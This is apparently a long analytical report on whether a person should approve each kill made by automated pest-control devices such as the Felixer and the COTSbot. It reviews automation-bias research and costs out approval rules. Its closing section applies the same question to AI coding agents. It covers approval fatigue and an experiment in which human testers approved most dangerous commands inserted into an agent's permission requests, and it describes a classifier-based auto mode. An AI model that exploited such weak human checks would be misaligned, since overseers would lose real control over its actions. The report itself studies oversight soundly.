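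If Waiheke replaced its 1,800 spring traps with cages and staff walked to every one daily, they would make 657,000 checks a year, 14 times as many as now. With alarms, staff would have to go out only for captures and maintenance, provided that the law accepts an electronic check. Martin and Lea argue that a report every 12 hours does more than the English rule demands. Cages with alarms would need fewer visits than the present fortnightly rounds as long as they caught fewer than about seven animals per 100 trap-nights. Both Motupōhue rates in the table are below that, but the Chatham Islands rate is nearly 18.

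However, a visit to answer an alarm usually takes longer than a stop on a round, because a trapper on a round checks many traps in one trip. If it takes ten times as long, the break-even point drops to about 0.7 animals per 100 trap-nights. Cages would still make sense for scarce animals, such as the last stoats on an island, if the stoats will enter them, but they would be impractical for rats almost anywhere that rats are common. A cage is also out of use while it holds an animal, whereas a self-resetting trap can kill several in one night.

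The wait is also hard on the animal. In *Stress Assessment of Wild Boar (Sus scrofa) in Corral-Style Traps*, a person watching live video closed the gate remotely, and the boar then waited an average of 1 hour 32 minutes, and at most 2 hours 17 minutes, before somebody shot them. Most mink in monitored traps wait much less than 24 hours, but that can still mean a whole night in a cage.

Whether holding an animal is worse than killing it automatically depends on the device. A Multi-trap kills quickly, so holding the animal for an hour and a half is clearly worse for its welfare. The Felixer is slower. Four collared cats in Sturt took an average of 3.4 hours to stop moving after the gel hit them, and one took seven. A cat in a soft net that a ranger reaches within an hour or two could well suffer less, although the poisoned cats were probably not in distress that whole time.

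That comparison holds only where a ranger can reach the net within an hour or two. On Mt Te Kinga, servicing a trap could require a helicopter flight and a five-hour walk. Martin and Lea would rely on live-capture traps nearly everywhere, but they accept kill traps in very remote places that people can't always visit, if few non-target animals are likely to die.

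## Whether a person who approves each kill catches the device's mistakes

A cage gives a person time to decide, and a pile of corn sometimes does too, but the person can still decide wrongly. Psychologists have found that people who check machines tend to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly (automation bias), and that people who search pictures tend to miss rare things more often than common ones (the prevalence effect). Someone approving trap kills would be exposed to both, because every request includes the device's suggestion that the animal is a target, and the device is nearly always right, so its mistakes are rare.

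There seems to be no published experiment in which people approved or refused individual trap kills. The evidence comes from studies using flight simulators, mammograms, baggage screening and aircraft silhouettes, so its relevance depends largely on how closely those tasks resemble glancing at a photograph of an animal at night.

### Accepting a wrong suggestion

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias, which tested 80 students on a basic flight simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took it as a warning about cockpit design, and Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details. Each student flew eight flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pressing a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on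 the map or a gauge went into the red. Half the students had only the map and the gauges. The other half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers told this group that the aid made mistakes and that the map and gauges never did. Over the eight flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a look at the gauges or the map would have exposed each one. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility followed more of the wrong instructions. The aid still did more good than harm overall,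 because students with it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for the others.

In trapping, a wrong instruction would be a request to kill a kangaroo, and an unannounced event would be a cat that the device ignores. A person who gets used to waiting for requests may stop checking the record for cats that the device ignored.

Unlike the students, who were busy with a joystick, a person checking trap pictures would have only one task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that automation bias also appears in single-task work, possibly because the machine's output is hard to check. In an experiment summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms with the help of suggested ratings, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave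 the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An earlier review, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals.

### Missing what is rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner established the prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. They used pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. A person approving kills has to spot the wrong animal, and in Sturt National Park only 3.6% of requests would have been for one.

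Part of the effect may come from people pressing the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Those without that key missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when only 2% did. Those with it missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People had often seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. A trap that holds the animal could wait a few seconds after each approval in case the person changes their mind.

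Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, most of which used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time. They found that when targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before they report one, but are no worse at telling a target from something else. The increase in the evidence people demanded was large, nearly two standard deviations, but the smaller studies found the biggest increases, which suggests that publication bias has inflated the figure. Experts did not differ reliably from novices.

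Feedback also affected the shift, which was stronger when the researchers told people after every answer whether they had been right. Most people approving kills would not find out, because a refused cat walks away and a poisoned one dies hundreds of metres from the machine. Without feedback, people who sort items one at a time can drift the other way, counting more things as members of a category as its true members become rarer. The prevalence effect may therefore be weaker for trap pictures than in the laboratory, and some reviewers might start to mistake cats for bilbies.

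People miss very rare things even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The bilby in Sturt was one request in 304, or about 0.3%, which is between those two rates. A better device sends fewer wrong requests, so a person is probably less likely to notice each one.

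Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) studied people searching mammograms with computer prompts. People missed fewer cancers when the prompts were right, but missed a large proportion of them when the prompts were wrong.

### Experiments since 2025

The closest thing to a test of kill confirmation is a survey experiment with future army officers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) showed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy pictures of aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds, with some features hidden. The cadets decided from the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw the answer of an adviser, which the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their own. The researchers made some of the advice wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education,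 surveyed in 2022.

On the easier pictures, where people could check the advice, a statistical model estimated the chance of switching to a wrong answer from the AI at about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. These rates are far lower than the radiologists', probably partly because everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. An agency that tells its reviewers about the Felixer's 99.93% specificity might therefore get fewer refusals.

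Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, in which people reject correct advice. It seemed to occur on about 45% of trials in both groups, far more often than automation bias. But the count appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had no reason to change it, since it covers 1,592 trials among the public and all the easier trials with AI advice would total about 1,560. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of widespread distrust. Because of the same counting problem, the 8% and 18% may understate how often wrong advice changed a correct answer.

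People do sometimes distrust a device when it is right, and the result can be fatal. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. In trapping, distrust would usually mean refusing to let the trap kill a real cat. A reviewer who has once seen a Felixer flag a kangaroo as a target might refuse real cats for weeks.

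In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked people a question very similar in form to a kill request. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and asked whether the figure was correct. Participants were told that an AI had found the figures, but the researchers had written them. People caught 82% of the misspelt numbers and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for the task. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no difference, and neither did whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong.

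When people who rejected a figure also had to enter the correct one, they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy did not fall. A trap app that asks reviewers to explain refusals in writing, but not approvals, would push them towards approving kills. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but also rejected more correct figures.

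The evidence of automation bias is weaker for people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. The four that found none all used specialists on tasks that fitted their work, and three other such studies found only weak signs of it. Dratsch's radiologists are an exception. Even so, a ranger who knows the reserve and may find the dead bilby will probably check more carefully than a contractor who is paid by the picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists accountability, the task and the interface among the things that seem to affect the size of the bias.

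### Reading a photograph taken at night

Of these tasks, judging aircraft and checking figures are the most like approving a kill, because each presents one item, a suggested answer and a choice between yes and no. Searching for a letter or a tumour is less similar, because the animal in an approval request will usually be easy to find in the picture.

People skilled at reading trail-camera pictures can name the animal in most of them. In Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which members of the public label pictures from Tanzania, Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2015) found that the volunteers' combined answers matched the experts' on 96.6% of a test set. But several volunteers looked at each picture and could outvote one person's mistake, a check that is missing when one person approves a kill alone.

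Pedler and colleagues had no reason to hurry with their 17,425 Felixer photographs, but they still had to label 640 as "unknown animal", about 6% of the pictures that showed an animal. In another 111 pictures, all of kangaroos, they could identify only the family. They list better image quality among the improvements the machine needs. None of the animals in the 640 pictures had triggered the machine. An animal that triggers it is the right size, side-on and close to the camera, so a picture sent to a person for approval would probably be clearer than average. The count of 11 false firings also depends on people identifying animals from these photographs, so it is too low if they mistook some other animal for a cat.

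How many mistakes a person catches also depends on what the device used to make its decision. A laser-only Felixer doesn't use the photograph. One fired at a tumbleweed because of how it broke the beams, and anyone who saw the picture would have refused. A camera-based trap sends the person the same picture it used, so a blurred or badly lit image that the software misclassified may mislead the person too. Blackie's black possum, for example, could pass for a black cat on a phone screen, but a person would recognize it in a cage.

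The monitors on the mink traps in England almost entirely prevent automation bias, because their messages don't name a species, so the trapper looks into the cage with no suggestion to follow.

### What a veto would have changed in Sturt National Park

The Sturt trial produced 293 firings at cats and foxes and 11 at other things. Suppose a person had approved or refused each one, every animal had stayed until the person answered, and the person had refused 70% of the wrong requests and 2% of the right ones. The person would have prevented about eight false firings (11 × 0.7) and lost about six intended ones (293 × 0.02).

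The 70% matches the share of targets that Wolfe's searchers found when one picture in a hundred contained a target. Other experiments give very different figures, and the table applies each of them to the 11 wrong requests. The figures are only a rough guide, because rating a mammogram or pressing a button in a simulator differs from refusing a kill.

| If the reviewer did as well as | Share of wrong requests refused | False firings prevented, out of 11 |
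|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 20% | 2 |
| Students with a computer aid (Skitka) | 35% | 4 |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 46% | 5 |
| People searching for rare targets (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner) | 70% | 8 |
| Members of the public judging aircraft (Kahn and colleagues) | 82% | 9 |
| People who could correct their last answer (Fleck and Mitroff) | 90% | 10 |
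| Cadets judging aircraft (Kahn and colleagues) | 92% | 10 |

The rate of mistaken refusals matters just as much, because the reviewer sees far more cats than wrong requests. At 0.5% the programme loses one or two intended firings, at 5% about 15, and at 10% about 29. In Fleck and Mitroff's laboratory search for rare targets, people reported an absent target less than 1% of the time. But those displays were clear, and the rate would be higher for a reviewer who refused whenever a night picture left some doubt. If a prevented false firing and a lost cat counted the same, a reviewer who caught 70% of the wrong requests would do as much good as harm at a mistaken refusal rate of 2.6%.

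Approving a false firing and refusing to fire at a cat are rarely equally serious mistakes. Pedler and colleagues think the nine kangaroos were probably unharmed, since an average female red kangaroo would have to swallow the contents of ten cartridges to have an even chance of dying, and an average male 22. The bilby probably survived too, and one false target was a tumbleweed. So the best reviewer in the table would probably have saved no lives, while a slightly careless one would have let several cats go on hunting. If the trap killed with a blow, each false firing at an animal would kill it, and the same eight refusals would matter far more.

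The veto also becomes more valuable as cats become scarcer. With a tenth as many cats in the park, the same reviewer would still have prevented eight false firings while losing less than one cat. Each lost cat would matter more then, though, since it may be one of the last.

With a much worse device, a reviewer would prevent many mistakes but may not prevent enough. At the rates that Rickards and colleagues found in Tasmania, a reviewer would have received 231 requests to spray devils and 480 to spray cats for every thousand passes by each species. If the reviewer refused 70% of the requests for devils, the machine would still have sprayed 69. Devils would make up about a third of the requests, so the prevalence effect would be weak, and a reviewer might miss only 7%, as Wolfe's searchers did when targets were common. Even then the machine would spray about 16. An agency that would not accept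 the device without a reviewer should probably not accept it with one.

At the other extreme, the Felixer with the AI camera fired at about 54 cats in the Sturt trial and at nothing else. A reviewer who wrongly rejected 2% of cats would have let about one escape without preventing any false firings.

A veto can only stop firings, so it would not have helped on the 852 passes when the Sturt machines failed to fire at a cat. But a reviewer could make it safer to run the device on a looser setting. At the Sturt rates, switching the laser-only models from conservative to standard mode raises firings per thousand passes from about 206 to 408 for cats and from four to 23 for kangaroos. A reviewer who vetoed 2% of the firings at cats and 70% of those at kangaroos would cut the standard-mode figures to 400 and seven. Compared with conservative mode without a reviewer, the device would fire at nearly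 twice as many cats and three more kangaroos per thousand passes. This is the strongest argument for a reviewer in the Sturt figures, but it doesn't apply to a Felixer, because the cat would be gone before the reviewer answered. It could apply to a device that holds the animal or keeps it feeding.

### Ways to improve the checking

Defenders of per-kill confirmation can reply that a programme could help reviewers catch mistakes by planting test cases among the requests, asking reviewers to judge before they see the machine's answer, adding a second reviewer, or shortening the shifts.

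There is good evidence that planting test cases helps people spot rare targets. Many countries already require this at airports, where software projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a version of this with 102 students, who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 real displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 planted displays that all contained a T, or added a block of 50 in which half did, the students found more of the Ts in the real displays and gave hardly any false alarms. Further experiments suggested that planted cases work by making the target seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the gain.

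The improvement was mostly limited to targets like the planted ones. When the students had to look for both T and O, their detection of each letter improved in proportion to how often the researchers had planted it. Planted pictures of kangaroos would therefore help a reviewer to catch kangaroos, but would help much less with bilbies, and probably not at all with an animal that nobody thought to plant. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies for the prevalence effect in 2007, and only a burst of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. It also increased false alarms, which for a trap would mean that the reviewer wrongly refused to kill more cats.

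Planting cases would take little of a reviewer's time. At Becker's ratio of one planted case to five real ones, a reviewer who answered 118 requests a night for 1,800 Felixers would get 24 extra pictures and need about 12 more minutes. The agency could use the machines' own pictures, since they photograph every kangaroo that they correctly ignore. It could also measure how many wrong requests each reviewer catches, and use that figure in the veto calculation instead of the 70%. Airport screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to take remedial training, and an agency could require the same of its reviewers.

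Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* reports that people reading medical images likewise rely more on computer marks shown at the start than on marks shown after they have made a first decision. An approval screen could show the picture without the word "cat" and ask what the animal is. This would not hide much, though, because the reviewer knows that the trap sends a request only when it has found a target. To hide the machine's answer properly, the agency would have to mix in enough pictures of animals that the machine ignored. The planted cases would partly serve this purpose too.

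The evidence on a second reviewer is mixed. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024) conclude in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* that people who miss a visible target usually do so at random, so they may well find it on a second look. If two reviewers each independently miss 30% of the wrong requests, both will miss only 9% of them. Letting either reviewer refuse a request would then have prevented ten of the 11 false firings in Sturt instead of eight. But two reviewers would also mistakenly refuse more requests, about 4% instead of 2%, so the programme would lose about 12 intended firings instead of six. It would also have to wait for the slower answer each time.

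In experiments, pairs have often done no better than people working alone. Wolfe's team found in 2007 that searching in pairs did not help, although Becker and colleagues cite another study in which a second reader did. Skitka repeated the simulator task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, and the pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as the students working alone. People may check less when they know a colleague is also checking. Reviewers who worked separately, without seeing each other's answers, might do better.

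In Skitka's second experiment, telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but did not help them catch events that the aid failed to announce. Spending an hour teaching reviewers about the bias would be sensible, though even the trained students followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

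Motivation may help as well. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports improvements from both methods. False feedback means telling people that they missed targets when they had not. An agency that did this to its reviewers would probably get more refusals, both correct and mistaken, and would deserve their distrust when they found out.

The evidence for shorter shifts is less direct. Fleck and Mitroff found that people had been answering faster just before they missed a target than just before they found one, which suggests that a break could interrupt a careless run. But those people judged 1,400 displays in about 80 minutes. A person approving kills overnight would have minutes between requests, and would more likely be sleepy than hasty. Becker and colleagues suggest using planted cases to see when a searcher's performance dips and a break is due.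 With enough planted cases, an agency could learn when in the night its reviewers start approving kangaroos by mistake, and end the shift before then.

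## Arrangements that ask a person about some kills and not others

A programme can spare its reviewers many of those night-time requests by asking them about only some of the kills, or only while a device is new. Engineers and land agencies have tried several versions. Most cost less than approving every kill, but most still allow some kind of mistake that nobody notices until the animal is dead.

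### The COTSbot, which needed approval until it had passed its trial

Roboticists at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) required a person to approve each kill while they tested the COTSbot, and dropped the requirement once the robot had performed well. The COTSbot hunts crown-of-thorns starfish, which are native to the Great Barrier Reef but breed in outbreaks that strip the coral. QUT (2015) blames them for about 40% of the reef's loss of coral cover. The robot can search for eight hours and carries enough bile salts for 200 injections, each of which can kill a starfish.

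Dayoub, Dunbabin and Corke first tested the software in a laboratory by moving a camera on a robotic arm over life-size pictures of starfish, as they describe in *Robotic detection and tracking of Crown-of-Thorns starfish* (2015). Later, on the reef, a tether linked the robot to a boat with Wi-Fi. The researchers watched through its cameras, checked every starfish it identified and approved each injection beforehand, according to Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous underwater vehicle designed to destroy harmful starfish successfully deployed* (2017). Once satisfied, they let it work alone and monitored it.

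The trial went well by the team's account. *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives an accuracy of 99% after several hundred runs. But QUT does not seem to have published the number of injections the researchers refused, which would show what the approval stage contributed.

An approval stage tests a device on real kills, which photo-only mode cannot do. But the stage is temporary, and someone has to decide when to end it. Even if the reviewer refuses none of the 200 injections in a full load, the mistake rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of three. Refusals also undercount mistakes if the reviewer misses some, and here the reviewers had built the robot and wanted it to pass. A new reef or a software update would be a good reason to resume approvals, but a one-off trial doesn't provide for that.

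Approving each injection also couldn't settle whether a particular starfish should die, because that depends on how many others are nearby. ASME reports that one starfish on about a hectare of coral does little damage, while 15 are unsustainable. People therefore make that judgement when they choose where to send the robot.

The COTSbot never went into wide use. It was big and expensive and needed an expert to run it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Sea-Star Murdering Robots Are Deployed in the Great Barrier Reef*. Its smaller successor, RangerBot, launched in 2018 with five working units, and the lead engineer, Matthew Dunbabin, hoped they would soon give early warning of outbreaks. That year QUT also adapted the design to spread coral larvae on damaged reefs. QUT aimed to have more than 200 units in use by 2025, according to its *Restoring our reefs and oceans*.

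Dunn (2024), in *Crown of Thorns Starfish On the Great Barrier Reef*, found no video of either robot injecting a starfish, and no online mention of RangerBot doing so after 2018. Dunn works for a company that makes a rival human-piloted drone, but the reef's research funders also funded other approaches instead. Bonin, Robillot and colleagues (2022), in *COTS Control Innovation Program Investment Plan*, report that 21 stakeholders compared seven research strategies and least liked the one centred on new control methods, partly because of its technical and regulatory risks.

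In mid-2025 the reef's managers received a towed camera system instead. According to *The COTS Surveillance System (CSS)* (Bainbridge, Armin and colleagues, 2025), the software detects starfish with 87% accuracy and notifies staff on the boat, who can either snorkel down to confirm or call in the control team. Xinhua's *Scientists attract wild starfish using natural lure on Great Barrier Reef* (2026) reports that divers still inject each starfish by hand and that a fifth outbreak since the 1960s is emerging in the north.

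So a person decides on every starfish, though this is probably due more to cost and caution about new methods than to any principle about killing. Dunn cites official figures for 2023–24 of 50,227 starfish in 16,657 hours, or one every 20 minutes. Much of that time presumably goes on finding them, so it also makes sense for the camera to help with the search and a person to make the decision.

### Asking only about uncertain identifications

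When the COTSbot's software could not tell whether something was a crown-of-thorns starfish, the robot photographed it for a person to check later, and the team used the answers to improve the software. The delay did little harm, because starfish move slowly and QUT planned to send divers a few days after the robot anyway.

Sending a person only the least certain identifications can make the reviewer more accurate as well as less busy. Suppose a device identifies 1,000 animals as targets, 20 of them wrongly, and sends a person only the 50 with the lowest confidence scores. If 12 of the wrong ones are among those 50, the reviewer sees a mistake in about one in four pictures instead of one in 50, so the prevalence effect should be much weaker.

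The trap kills the other eight animals without a person checking, because the software is confident about them. That confidence is likely to be mistaken when the animal is a lookalike species. The laser-only Felixer can't use this method because it only determines whether an animal meets its rule and produces no confidence score.

### Automatic locks

The lock that protects kea and weka from the NZ Auto Traps device depends on the same software that identifies the device's targets, so it won't protect a young weka that the software mistakes for a rat.

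The Felixer's pet tags avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the animal looks like. Any tag within 30 metres switches the machine off for one minute. *Felixer™ Feral Cat Grooming Trap Study* (Bettink, Townsend and Durack, 2023) reports a photo-only trial on farms near Dryandra in Western Australia, in which two pet cats wore tags. The machine identified the cats as targets ten times, and the tags blocked all ten. That is encouraging, but with only ten trials the tags' true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The test on dogs shows less about the tags, because the machine never identified a dog as a target even without one.

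One of the cats lost its collar and tag. Bettink and colleagues recommend that owners keep their cats in enclosures. Tags also protect only animals that somebody has caught and fitted with one, which is easy for farm cats but impractical for most wild animals.

### A pause in which someone can stop the kill

A device could announce that it is about to kill, wait for a set time, and go ahead unless somebody objects. The closest real case is the last stage of the COTSbot trial, when the researchers monitored a robot that no longer needed their approval. Once it detected a starfish, it dropped about 20 centimetres, injected and rose again, all in about five seconds, so a person had less than five seconds to stop it. A longer pause would have been feasible, since waiting 30 seconds before each of 200 injections would take 100 minutes of an eight-hour mission.

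When a trap pauses so that a reviewer can veto the kill, the kill goes ahead if the reviewer is asleep or the connection is broken. If a reviewer answers in time for half the requests and catches 70% of the mistakes among those, the pause prevents only 35% of false firings. If each kill needed confirmation instead, the trap would not fire when a request went unanswered. A pause therefore suits programmes where missed targets matter more than false firings. It doesn't suit the Felixer, because the cat leaves during the pause.

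### Checking the record and switching the device off

Australia already has most of what it needs to review firings afterwards. Bettink and colleagues report that the national pesticide regulator makes uploading records to the shared Felixer database a condition of use. An agency could add a rule that returns a machine to photo-only mode, for example after one firing at a non-target species that a single dose could kill, or after three firings in a month at other non-target animals. It should write the rule before arming the machine, because staff who have spent months on a programme will be tempted to excuse another firing at a kangaroo.

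Such a rule cannot save the first animals a machine fires on by mistake, but it works much faster when machines share their records. In Sturt National Park, the older models fired by mistake about once every 430 nights. If an upgrade made them ten times worse, a single machine would take about 43 nights on average to make a first mistake, while nine machines together would take about five. But the Felixers there stored their data on USB flash drives, so nobody would have known until someone collected the drives.

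Checking a random sample takes less work and is good at exposing a bad classifier, such as the trap software on Motupōhue, but it is much worse at finding rare mistakes. If someone had checked a random tenth of the 304 firings in Sturt, they would have had a 31% chance of seeing none of the 11 false ones and a 90% chance of missing the bilby. Checking all 304 would take about two and a half hours, so there is no reason to sample them.

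Sampling makes more sense for the 17,121 passes when the Sturt machines did not fire. A random 500 pictures from those passes would include about 25 cats, enough for a rough estimate of how many cats the machines did not fire at.

### A rule for deciding when to ask

Whether to ask a person about each kill at a particular site depends on what asking saves and what it costs. Asking is worthwhile when

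p × H × c > A + (1 − p) × L × V

On the left, p is the chance that the animal the device is about to kill is a non-target, H is the harm done if the device fires at a non-target, and c is the chance that asking prevents that harm. On the right, A is the burden of asking, L is the share of correct kills lost because the animal leaves or the person wrongly refuses, and V is the value of a correct kill.

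H and V are the hardest values to estimate. The calculations below use dollars, which are crude but put everything in one unit. The Sturt programme paid a shooter A$299 per cat, so V is A$300. The reviewer is paid A$60 an hour and takes 30 seconds per request, so A is A$0.50. As in the earlier veto calculation, the reviewer refuses 70% of wrong requests and 2% of right ones. The calculations for both sites also assume a hypothetical device that works like a Felixer but holds the animal until the reviewer answers.

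| | Sturt National Park, outside the fenced sanctuary | Tasmanian sites with devils |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that are for non-targets (p) | 10 of 302, or 3.3% | 32%, assuming that devils and cats pass equally often |
| Assumed harm of a false firing (H) | A$3 for a kangaroo (A$300 × 1% chance of death), nothing for a tumbleweed | A$1,000 for a devil (A$10,000 × 10% chance of death) |
| Harm prevented per request | A$0.06 | A$227 |
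| Cost and lost kills per request | A$6.30 | A$4.56 |
| Ask? | No | Yes |

In the desert, asking clearly costs more than it saves. The kangaroos would almost certainly survive, so the reviewer's 30 seconds alone cost more than the harm prevented. This would be true even if a kangaroo were valued at A$10,000 instead of A$300. If the device instead killed with a blow and every kangaroo died, asking would prevent about A$6.26 of harm per request, almost exactly what it costs.

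All this assumes somebody is already awake to answer requests from a large network. A reviewer paid A$100 a night to be on call for Sturt alone would cost about A$300 per request.

The answer is different for the fenced sanctuary in the same park. One of the two firings there was at a bilby, so p is roughly a half, though two firings are very little evidence. Suppose that a bilby is worth A$10,000 and has a 20% chance of dying from one dose, and that removing the cat is worth the A$8,210 that Pedler and colleagues spent on the Felixers there. If a Felixer could wait for a reply, asking would prevent A$700 of harm per request and cost about A$83. But it can't wait, so asking would lose the cat nearly every time, and on these numbers it was better to let the machine fire without asking.

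### The same sum with Tasmanian devils

The 10% chance of death for devils is a guess based on doses. Each cartridge holds 8 mg of poison, and Rickards and colleagues give the dose that kills half of devils as 4.2 mg per kilogram. One cartridge is therefore that dose for a devil of 1.9 kg, while an independent youngster of 2.5 kg would need 1.3 cartridges and an adult of 8 kg about four. The guess leaves out seizures and other sickness from smaller doses, and harm to young in the pouch. The calculation also leaves out wombats, which the machines misidentified on 12% of only 25 passes.

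On these figures, a machine that fires without asking does about A$122 more harm than good per firing, while one with a reviewer does about A$101 more good than harm per request. But if a devil's chance of dying were 20% instead of 10%, the reviewer's gain would shrink to about A$4. An agency shouldn't spray an endangered animal when the expected gain depends so heavily on a guess about its chance of dying.

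Requiring approval for a real Felixer would effectively switch it off. On these figures, that is the right choice where Tasmanian devils live, but in Sturt it would lose about A$290 worth of cat control per firing.

Rickards and colleagues suggest using Felixers on islands without devils. They also considered avoiding the weeks when young devils leave their mothers, but they doubt that timing alone would remove the risk. The facial tumour disease has led some females to breed younger and later in the season, so small devils are present for much more of the year. A cage trap avoids these problems where somebody can get to it, since a person can let the devil go.

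### Where each side would reject the rule

Someone who thinks a person must decide on every kill, whatever the error rate, would reject the rule at p. If the device never made a mistake, p would be zero and the rule would never require asking a person. But someone with this view objects to any killing that no person has considered, whether of a cat or a kangaroo.

The rule could include that by adding a fixed amount to the left-hand side for every death that a person has considered. In Sturt, any amount above about A$6.24 would make asking worthwhile, if the cats stayed long enough for a person to answer. Many people might accept that as a fair description of what they care about. Anyone who applies Asaro's argument to animals would not, because that argument treats a human decision as a condition of being allowed to kill at all, which no price can represent. They would give up the Felixer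 and use cages or shooters, even if more cats escaped and ate more native animals.

They could also object that the rule treats every refusal to kill a target as an error, so Ned's decision to spare his possum would count as a lost kill. The rule judges mistakes by the agency's target list. People who want a person present so that someone can depart from the list won't accept a calculation that counts each departure as an error.

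Supporters of policy-level authorization have a more practical objection. The rule compares asking a person with leaving the device as it is, but they would rather change the device or move it. If a machine is wrong so often that asking prevents A$227 of harm each time, they would say that nobody should have armed it there, and that a reviewer only helps keep a bad machine in use. The devil figures support them, since moving the machine to an island without devils eliminates that mistake.

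Otherwise the rule fits their view well. Somebody has to work out the answer in advance from test results, for one version of the device at one kind of site, then accept that answer and redo the work after an upgrade. The Felixers with the AI camera fired at about 54 cats in Sturt and at nothing else, so their p could be anything from zero to about 5%. Where p falls in that range makes no difference to the answer in open desert, but it could determine the answer at a site with a species that one dose can kill.

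## What the comparison suggests for human oversight of other AI decisions

Programmers, armies and European lawmakers face much the same choice as the land agencies. They can have a person approve each act of an AI system, or let the system act freely within limits that people set beforehand. The best figures on approving each act come from programming, because programmers do it many times a day and their software records it.

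### Coding agents and their permission requests

A coding agent is an AI model that writes software by opening and editing files, running commands and sending the results elsewhere. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users tired of the requests could confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage, or switch off all the requests, which was easier but much less safe.

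Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that let an agent do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, wrote that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

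Users approved 97% of the requests that did appear. This is weaker evidence of careless approval than it seems, because most commands are harmless. Someone who judged every Felixer request in Sturt National Park correctly would have approved 96%.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding tasks, and partway through each session it changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 143 of these, or 13.6%. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists were right more often than that when a suggested rating was wrong. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

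The testers were not working on their own projects and risked nothing, so a developer protecting a real database would probably do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because its product gets more done with fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who dropped the approval requests propose about 25% more code changes.

Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and small-team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user chooses otherwise. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking for approval. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps. OpenAI offers a similar mode for its coding agent.

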